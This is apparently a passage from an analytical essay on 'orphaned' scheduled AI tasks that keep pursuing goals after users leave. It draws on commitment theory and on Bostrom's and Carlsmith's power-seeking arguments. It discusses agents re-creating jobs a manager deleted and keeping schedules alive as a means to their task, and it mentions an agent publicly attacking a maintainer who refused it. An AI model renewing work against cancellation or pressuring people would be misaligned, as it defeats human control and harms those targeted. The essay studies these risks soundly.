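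Cohen and Levesque's theory doesn't specify what q should contain. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises them for leaving the "other reasons" for abandoning a persistent goal unanalysed. This omission is serious for orphaned tasks because almost all of their failures involve those reasons.

Some agent designs drop goals even less readily. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes a programming language in which an agent follows *blind commitment* by default, dropping a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. The table applies the three kinds of commitment to a single purchase of 100 units and assumes that the agent learns of each event.

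| Commitment | The parts arrive | The supplier stops making the part | The firm stops making the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Goal ends | Goal continues | Goal continues |
| Persistent goal | Goal ends | Goal ends | Goal continues |
| Persistent goal with q = "the firm makes the pump" | Goal ends | Goal ends | Goal may end |

### An order without its escape condition

In the price case, the goal is for the firm to have another 100 units, bought at under $40 each. While the buyer reads the summaries, the arrangement behaves as though this goal had the condition "as long as the buyer wants this", because the buyer would cancel the order if they no longer wanted the parts. But the condition was never in the prompt, and the buyer supplied it by reading the summaries. When the buyer stops paying attention, what remains behaves like a persistent goal without that condition, although nobody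 has deleted anything from the prompt.

Shapiro and Brewka's *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes the closest formal analogue to such an order. It starts from a framework in which an agent adopts a goal when somebody requests it and stays committed unless the same person cancels the request. The paper extends this framework so that the agent also gives up goals it believes are impossible. A buyer who has died can't cancel a request, and a purchasing manager can do so only if the designers add a rule that lets someone other than the requester cancel it.

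Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that q could be used to let a commitment lapse at an expiry date, which gives the same result as a lease. An expiry date is also much easier for an agent to evaluate than "the buyer wants this", because any instance can check the date but would have to find out what the buyer wants.

Their main subject is commitment between partners, and it explains why an orphaned agent's behaviour can look reasonable from one side. They imagine two drivers, one leading the other until the second recognises the way home. If each intends only to do his own part, the leader might realise that he is lost and speed off, leaving the other puzzled. In a *joint* commitment, a driver who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible has to tell his partner. Each can then keep going without constantly checking on the other, because he expects to be told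 if the effort has become pointless.

The price agent also keeps going without checking on its partner, and it receives no signal to stop. If the buyer and the agent had a joint commitment, then the buyer who heard in March that the pump was ending would presumably owe the agent a message, but few people think they owe notice to software. Levesque and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that partners can always reach agreement about the state of the goal, but after 30 April the agent has no partner to agree with.

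### Where the fit fails

The definition requires x to have the goal at every moment until an exit condition is met. Between Monday's run and Tuesday's, no instance exists to have a goal or a belief. One could reply that a sleeping buyer still believes the part costs $38, in the sense that the buyer would say so if woken. The file and the model would likewise produce the right behaviour if something started a run.

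But the default price job fails even this looser test. Once Monday's instance has bought 100 units, it has every reason to believe that p is true, and the goal may end. Tuesday's instance has no record of the purchase, so it again believes that p is false. An agent with a persistent goal can be wrong about whether it has succeeded, but it shouldn't forget a success. The purchase log suggested earlier would fix this, since it could stand in for a lasting belief.

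It isn't obvious what else in the system should count as a belief. The theory defines beliefs by what holds across a set of possible worlds, and Creel notes that this definition isn't grounded in how real systems are built. The log might show one order while the model infers from a confusing web page that there were two. The theory requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent, so somebody would have to decide whether the system believes there was one order or two.

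Creel also points out that an agent may misunderstand its own commitments, because it doesn't have to know that it will keep the goal until it believes p true or impossible. That favours treating the series as a single agent, since no instance needs to know that it is part of that agent. The theory's purpose also favours this view, because Cohen and Levesque offered a specification for designers, and a designer can require a whole system to behave in a certain way without caring which part of it holds the belief.

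A standing order such as "keep 300 units in stock" poses a different problem, because a persistent goal must concern something the agent believes to be false now. While the warehouse holds 300 units, there is no persistent goal, and a new one begins each time the stock falls below that. The standing order is therefore better described as a source of persistent goals than as a persistent goal.

Repeated purchases cause trouble for a related reason, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh identified in 1992. An agent that has just done something believes it has done it, and therefore can't have a persistent goal of having done it. So by the original definitions, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), a conference paper that shares its title with the thesis, solves this by tying each action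 to an expected outcome. For example, a lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time.

In the price order, each month's 100 units are for that month's pumps. Once the firm stops making pumps, the July purchase no longer serves that purpose, and the agent would be buying for the sake of buying. Creel and colleagues conclude from Singh's criticisms that agents shouldn't intend an action for its own sake, so the orphaned order is more clearly wrong under their version of the theory than under the original.

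Singh also showed that a persistent goal could require too little action. He imagined having the persistent goal that the German politician Helmut Kohl should stand on top of Mount Everest. As long as Singh never came to believe this was impossible, and was always right about whether it had happened, a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's implied that Kohl would eventually get there, even if nobody tried. Creel and colleagues therefore add the assumption that agents don't put off acting for ever. The same problem arises in practice when someone deletes the timer for a standing order. New instances still load the text, but they may never act on it, and under the amended theory the order isn't a commitment.

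Cohen and Levesque also assumed that no agent persists in a goal forever. A price job without an end date meets this assumption only because somebody will eventually switch off the server.

### Four tests for five cases

The four tests below compare the accounts on particular cases. The first two are based on the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's list of what intentions do in practical reasoning, as reported by Creel. Among other things, intentions should lead an agent to make and revise plans, and they should last until the agent believes the aim is impossible or the original reason is gone. The other two tests concern how much the arrangement can do without a person.

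- *New means*: when the usual method fails, does the arrangement try another?
- *Noticing*: does it stop or pause when it has succeeded or can't succeed?
- *Renewal*: when one run ends, has that run itself arranged for the next?
- *Revision*: can a run change the plan or instruction that later runs will follow?

A "yes" scores one point and a "partly" half a point. Each case has an absent user and no special safeguards.

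The *looping script* is the buyer's original program. The *daily summary* is a scheduled job that starts an agent each morning to report the supplier's prices. The *self-repairing watcher* is a script with the $40 rule that calls a model to rewrite the faulty code whenever it can't read the page. The *standing order with planning* tells an agent to keep 300 units in stock, and each instance of the agent reads and updates a saved plan.

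The fifth case is a *job that re-creates its own schedule*, modelled on sample code from Cloudflare. The original waits for a video service to finish a file, but the same code could wait for a late delivery of parts. Each time it runs, the job checks the status with the supplier. If the status is "complete" or "failed", it records the result and ends. Otherwise it schedules another check, waiting longer each time, up to ten minutes.

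| Case | New means | Noticing | Renewal | Revision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping script | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Daily summary | Partly | No | No | No | ½ |
| Self-repairing watcher | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 2 |
| Job that re-creates its own schedule | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Standing order with planning | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | 3 |

The daily summary gets half a point because an instance can find a page that has moved, though the next instance has to find it again. The watcher can detect that it failed to read a price but not that the parts are unwanted, and it can change its code but not the $40 rule. The standing order pauses when the warehouse is full, but it could detect that the firm no longer needs the part only if it had access to something like the production plan. The order's text remains for the next run, but a person set the timer that starts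 each run.

The watcher and the self-scheduling job tie in the middle of the ranking, but they do well on different tests, so their order depends on which test matters most. The watcher leads by three points to two if finding new means counts double, and the job leads by three to two and a half if noticing does. The standing order comes first either way.

In practice, an agent's score depends on its permissions. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, managed its own reminders and could edit the file describing its character. It would score a full point each for renewal and revision, and would score higher overall than all five of these cases.

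The accounts of what a goal is give less tidy verdicts. If goals require original intentionality, none of the five has one, and the buyer's former goal is the only one there ever was. If a historical function is enough, all five keep theirs after the buyer leaves. If function depends on present use, all five lose it unless someone finds a use for their output. The remaining accounts distinguish between them:

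| Case | Fits Cohen and Levesque's definition? | Does the intentional stance predict better than the design? | Could the whole arrangement be a lasting agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping script | No, because it buys again after succeeding | No | The process lasts, but hardly as an agent |
| Daily summary | No, because each day's goal ends with that day's report | Within a run, but the timer explains the rest | Hardly, since only a prompt and a timer connect the runs |
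| Self-repairing watcher | Partly, because it persists through failure but also buys again after success | For repairs, though not for purchases | Arguably, since its repairs carry over |
| Job that re-creates its own schedule | Closely, if its status records count as beliefs | No | Only in the thin sense of a named object with stored state |
| Standing order with planning | It produces persistent goals whenever stock is low | Yes, including across runs | It has the best claim |

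The self-scheduling job fits the formal definition better than any of the others. "Complete" corresponds to believing p, "failed" corresponds to believing that p will never be true, and the job continues until one of them arrives. But it contains no language model, and anyone can predict its behavior by reading a few lines of code. The definition specifies how long a commitment should last but includes almost nothing about how inventively an agent should pursue it.

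The job also has no q. Suppose the supplier goes bankrupt and its website keeps returning "pending". The sample code doesn't limit the number of attempts, so within an hour the job would settle into checking every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. These checks use few resources, so they are more likely to go unnoticed.

Of the five cases, only the standing order with planning has a goal that plausibly lasts from one run to the next on the intentional stance. Its file, timer and model also look the most like a single lasting agent, because the saved plan that carries the goal over also ties the instances together. A case of a goal persisting without any agent would have to adapt well across runs while having little that connects them, and none of the five does.

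## What the case for catastrophic AI risk needs from such persistence

A standing order with a saved plan comes close to being a goal that outlasts its user, but buying unneeded pump parts is far from catastrophic. People who argue that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control broadly expect developers to build far more capable systems that pursue objectives, some of which will conflict with what people want. A system with a conflicting objective would try to gain power and avoid being stopped, because both would help it succeed. Proponents of this argument disagree about how long an objective must last for this to happen, and whether the model itself must hold it.

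### The goals that Bostrom, Carlsmith and Grace describe

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known argument that a machine would protect itself. Suppose an agent has a final goal, one it wants for its own sake, and the goal extends into the future. If the agent is still around later, it can do things that make success more likely, so it has a reason to stay around even if it places no value on its own survival.

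The argument depends on the goal extending into the future, and the same prompt could produce a goal that does or one that doesn't. An instance whose goal is to carry out this morning's price check can finish in minutes and would gain nothing by continuing to exist, but one whose goal is for the firm to have cheap parts all year has a reason to care what happens after today.

Bostrom also argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He considers keeping these goals more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself or move between machines. He suggests it may make more sense to tell such processes apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. The instances that run a price check over a year look a little like one of these threads, but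 they share only a prompt, and each may follow it simply because it was trained to follow instructions.

An agent with a limited goal may keep acting after reaching it. In one of Bostrom's footnotes, an agent that has met its goal of making 32 paperclips keeps using resources to check the count, because checking sacrifices nothing relevant to its goal and no other action scores higher. This assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score, which poorly describes an instance that places an order, sends a summary and ends.

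Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) requires less persistence. Its author, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- *advanced capabilities*: the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or political strategy
- *agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world
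- *strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people

Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that a system's objectives are long-term or stay the same in all circumstances. A system can count as a planner once it has a task, even if it has no objectives the rest of the time. Its parts don't have to be planners either. He imagines automating a chief executive's work with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into smaller tasks. None of these programs aims to raise earnings, but the combined system plans to do so. A file, a timer and a model could together count as a planner in the same way, so Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single lasting agent.

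He does think long-term objectives are more dangerous, because they leave more time to gain and use power and can justify accepting a loss now for a benefit later. Short-term objectives might therefore make systems safer, but he expects strong demand for systems that run factories and companies over long periods.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether a model might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. This would require a *beyond-episode goal*, which is not the same as a goal that outlasts a single run. An episode is the period whose consequences training teaches the model to care about. If developers trained a model on tasks that last for simulated weeks, an instance could plan for next Tuesday, after its own run ends, and still be planning within the episode.

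Models may develop beyond-episode goals because goals may not come with time limits by default. On the other hand, training penalises a model whenever it gives up reward within the episode for a later benefit. Carlsmith finds neither argument decisive, though he thinks such goals are more likely in models trained on long tasks, such as making money for a company over a year. A standing order is not evidence that a model has a beyond-episode goal, because the order disappears with the prompt, whereas such a goal would persist across many different prompts.

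In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether useful systems need to be goal-directed in the dangerous sense. She describes a range from a thermostat to a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. In between are "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it or making themselves more consistent. An AI might plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, yet never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour it learned.

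Buyers may prefer less goal-directed systems if strongly goal-directed ones do damage whenever their objectives are slightly wrong. The buyer in the price case wants an agent that can handle box pricing, not one that looks for ways to control the supplier. Grace also argues that danger requires long-term goals. For example, someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time earning money to invest in better chess.

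She presents these points as gaps in the argument that someone may be able to fill. Economic pressure also favours more goal-directed systems to some extent, but nobody knows how strong that pressure is or how much goal-directedness a disaster would take. In 2022 she guessed that AI systems were closer to bundles of reflexes. Agents that now plan and correct their own work for hours are more than that, but they wouldn't necessarily pursue an objective by any available means.

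### What an orphaned order supplies

In these accounts, a system would need four things to pursue an objective dangerously over months. The table shows which of them two orphaned orders would provide, assuming a capable model carries out the orders.

| Requirement | "Buy 100 units below $40" | "Keep us stocked at a low price", with a saved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ability | The model has it, but the task needs little of it | The model has it, and the task calls for it |
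| An objective that lasts longer than one run | The stored prompt supplies it | The order's text supplies it |
| Consistency between runs | High, because the rule leaves little to interpret | Depends on the saved plan and on how each instance reads the order |
| A reason to keep the arrangement going | None, since each run finishes its task | Possible, if an instance treats the schedule as a means of supply |

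Planning ability is the easiest requirement to meet. Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness includes whether a system can say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A capable model can probably write a good answer. But it must also use that knowledge when it makes plans, and an instance comparing a price with 40 has no reason to.

The stored text supplies the lasting objective, whether or not it counts as a goal. Carlsmith's account requires only that people can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a planner with that objective.

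Consistency is a harder condition to meet. Carlsmith treats it separately in a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, because a plan achieves little if the system that chose it doesn't follow through. He adds that people often fail at this too. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites Vending-Bench, a test of long-term coherence, as evidence that agents fail to behave consistently over extended periods. Newer models may do better, but *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) still lists drift from the goal as a problem that grows with the length of the work. Another problem is that software that shortens an agent's context to save space can erase constraints without warning.

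In that paper's trial, an agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward. It woke more than 200 times and turned to a human about two dozen times. An orphaned agent that asked as often would get no answers.

Even a small rate of lapses can make a long plan much less likely to succeed. If a plan takes 30 daily runs and each instance independently has a 95% chance of doing its part, the chance of completing it without a lapse is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% per run, it would be 74%. These figures are invented, and they understate the agent's chance of success because a later instance can often repair an earlier one's mistake. Still, they suggest that modest improvements in models could remove much of the protection that inconsistency now provides.

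### Whether it matters that the objective is outside the model

Orphaned orders are a reason to doubt that building models with goals limited to their current task, as some people propose, would be enough to make AI safe. A firm can have an agent pursue an objective for a year without a model that has year-long goals, by writing the objective in a file and setting a timer. Each short-lived instance will then continue the last one's work.

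Ordinary software can keep delegated work going even when no agent instance has any wish to survive. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a scheduler, separate from the agent, that during set active hours restarts any session that has stalled for longer than its normal period. In the system behind *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026), the operating system restarts an agent that crashes, and a health check ends and replaces one that stalls.

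The opposing view is that an objective in a file lacks the features that make goals dangerous in Bostrom's argument. Anyone with access can read, edit or delete it. Bostrom's argument gives agents a reason to resist changes only to their final goals, and he expects them to change their subgoals routinely. If an instance buys parts because it aims to do what its user asks, buying them is a subgoal, and the instance has no reason to resist when the user cancels the instruction.

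Nie and colleagues rely on this kind of visibility in their design for long-lived agents. Each scheduled activity has its own record and a defined place to deliver its results. They consider this arrangement easier to govern than an agent that is always on.

But a readable file protects a firm only if somebody reads it, and the person most likely to read the buyer's order was the buyer. Part of the working objective may also be stored elsewhere, such as in a saved plan or notes from earlier runs. The design by Nie and colleagues includes a hidden internal agent that runs periodically to reflect, plan and organise the system's stored information. It uses the same agenda as other scheduled work, so an administrator could find it, but a user who looked only at their own orders would not.

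Deleting the order may also fail to stop what it started, as with the stop command that left a process running. That was a cleanup failure, and there was no sign that the model was trying to keep the process alive. Li and colleagues point out, however, that agent products are designed as if the model will cooperate, whereas operating systems are designed for programs that may be hostile. If a model did have a reason to resist being stopped, many of the usual protections would be missing.

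### Keeping the schedule as a means to the task

The order itself could give an instance such a reason. An agent told to "keep us stocked" might renew an expiring job to protect the supply. That instance will end in a few minutes whether or not it renews the job, so it has no use for self-preservation. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself because doing so helps it achieve its goals. The same argument applies to preserving the timer, even if the model has no lasting goal of its own.

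The user sets both the objective and the expiry date, so an instance that treats the date as part of its instructions has no reason to get round it. Carlsmith notes that an objective can itself specify which ways of gaining power are acceptable, and a line saying "don't renew this job without approval" would do that. One of Grace's weak pseudo-agents might not look for a way round the date at all.

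However, the user may never have chosen the expiry date, since Anthropic set Claude Code's seven-day limit. An instance could reasonably infer that a user who still wants the parts would want the job renewed. That would be correct for an attentive user, but if the user has forgotten the order, renewing the job removes the only thing that would have stopped it. The instance can't easily tell which is the case, so it is safer for it to report the expiry and let the job end.

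Renewing an expiring job doesn't go against anyone's decision, but re-creating a job that a manager has deleted does. This could happen by accident if the manager deletes the timer but overlooks the order in the instruction file. Later, an instance that the firm started for other work could load the file, read that it should keep the firm stocked, find no timer and set one up. To the manager, the AI would seem to be resisting the deletion, although no instance had any record that someone had stopped the job.

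Writing "Purchasing ended this on 12 May" in the file would prevent the accident. It would also be a useful test, because an instance that read the line and still re-created the job would be pursuing the objective against a person's known wishes, which is the behaviour Bostrom and Carlsmith worry about.

### Whether agents extend their own assignments

Several 2026 systems let agents do this. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents over weeks of replayed real events. In one set-up, an agent can create, change and delete its own one-time and recurring triggers, and attach a note on what each is for. In *CORAL* (2026), where several agents work on open-ended research problems, an agent can change how often a manager program interrupts it to reflect, and can also add its own periodic prompts.

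The agent in *Springdrift* (2026) can schedule its own work sessions and recurring research tasks. By default, the software skips jobs once the agent has used 20 autonomous cycles or 500,000 tokens in an hour, and resumes them in the next hour. This limits how fast the agent works but not how long it continues, so at those settings it could run 480 cycles and use 12 million tokens every day until somebody noticed.

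No public study appears to measure how often agents use such tools to extend work that would otherwise have ended. The nearest evidence shows agents stopping too early. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* compares agents that set their own timers with agents that wait for a supervisor program to send them work. Agents that ran their own loops had silently stopped, paused to ask for input or lost their context, so the production system now leaves all scheduling to the supervisor. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied also rarely scheduled work unprompted, and the two relay agents ended their own jobs.

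This evidence probably understates the problem, because a team soon notices when an agent it depends on stops but may never notice one that keeps a useless job running.

Researchers could measure this behaviour directly by giving an agent a standing order and a job that is about to expire. In some runs they would not explain why the job ends, in others they would tell the agent that the user chose the date, and in others that a manager had just cancelled the work. They would then count how often the agent renewed the job and how often it reported doing so. If the agent never renewed the job in 60 runs with the manager's cancellation, the true renewal rate for that set-up would very probably be below 5%.

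### Accumulation and strategic pursuit

Leftover tasks can do harm just by piling up. They cost money, act on instructions that no longer apply, and leave behind access that nobody owns. Carlsmith compares harm of this general kind to nuclear contamination, which can spread and is hard to clean up, but doesn't try to spread or resist cleanup. He describes an AI that controls an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. That could be very harmful, but the AI doesn't try to gain control of anything else or stop people from correcting it.

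Harm by strategic pursuit involves a system that plans around the people who want to stop it. In practice, it differs most clearly from harm by accumulation when someone with the right to end a task removes its timer, processes and login, because a task that has merely accumulated then stays ended.

The documented cases mostly show leftover tasks and agents accumulating. They include the process that survived Claude Code's stop command, Ash's two endless shell scripts and the dormant agents that Arrakis counted. None shows a system planning around the people who could end the task.

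The agent MJ Rathbun is the hardest case to classify. If it published its attack on Scott Shambaugh without direction, as he thinks likely, it responded to his refusal by putting pressure on him. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include manipulating public discussion, so the post could count as a small instance. But there is no sign that the agent tried to keep itself running or resisted its operator. It also was not orphaned, because its operator supervised it poorly but was still answering its messages.

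Carlsmith considers it much harder for accumulated harm to become an existential catastrophe. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people step in. Orphaned tasks weaken this reassurance somewhat, because it depends on people noticing the problem. If 1,000 firms had forgotten purchasing jobs running on the same model, and an update made the model misread box prices, every firm might order ten times too much on the same morning. Payment limits, full warehouses and complaints would probably end the episode within days, because nothing in the system would be trying to prolong it.

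The larger concern is that an agent that seeks power, or a person using one, could take over accounts that these tasks leave open and nobody monitors. A supplier login would be of little use, but an administrator's key to a hospital or power network could be. Carlsmith's estimate of how much damage a system can do would then have to include everything accessible through those accounts.
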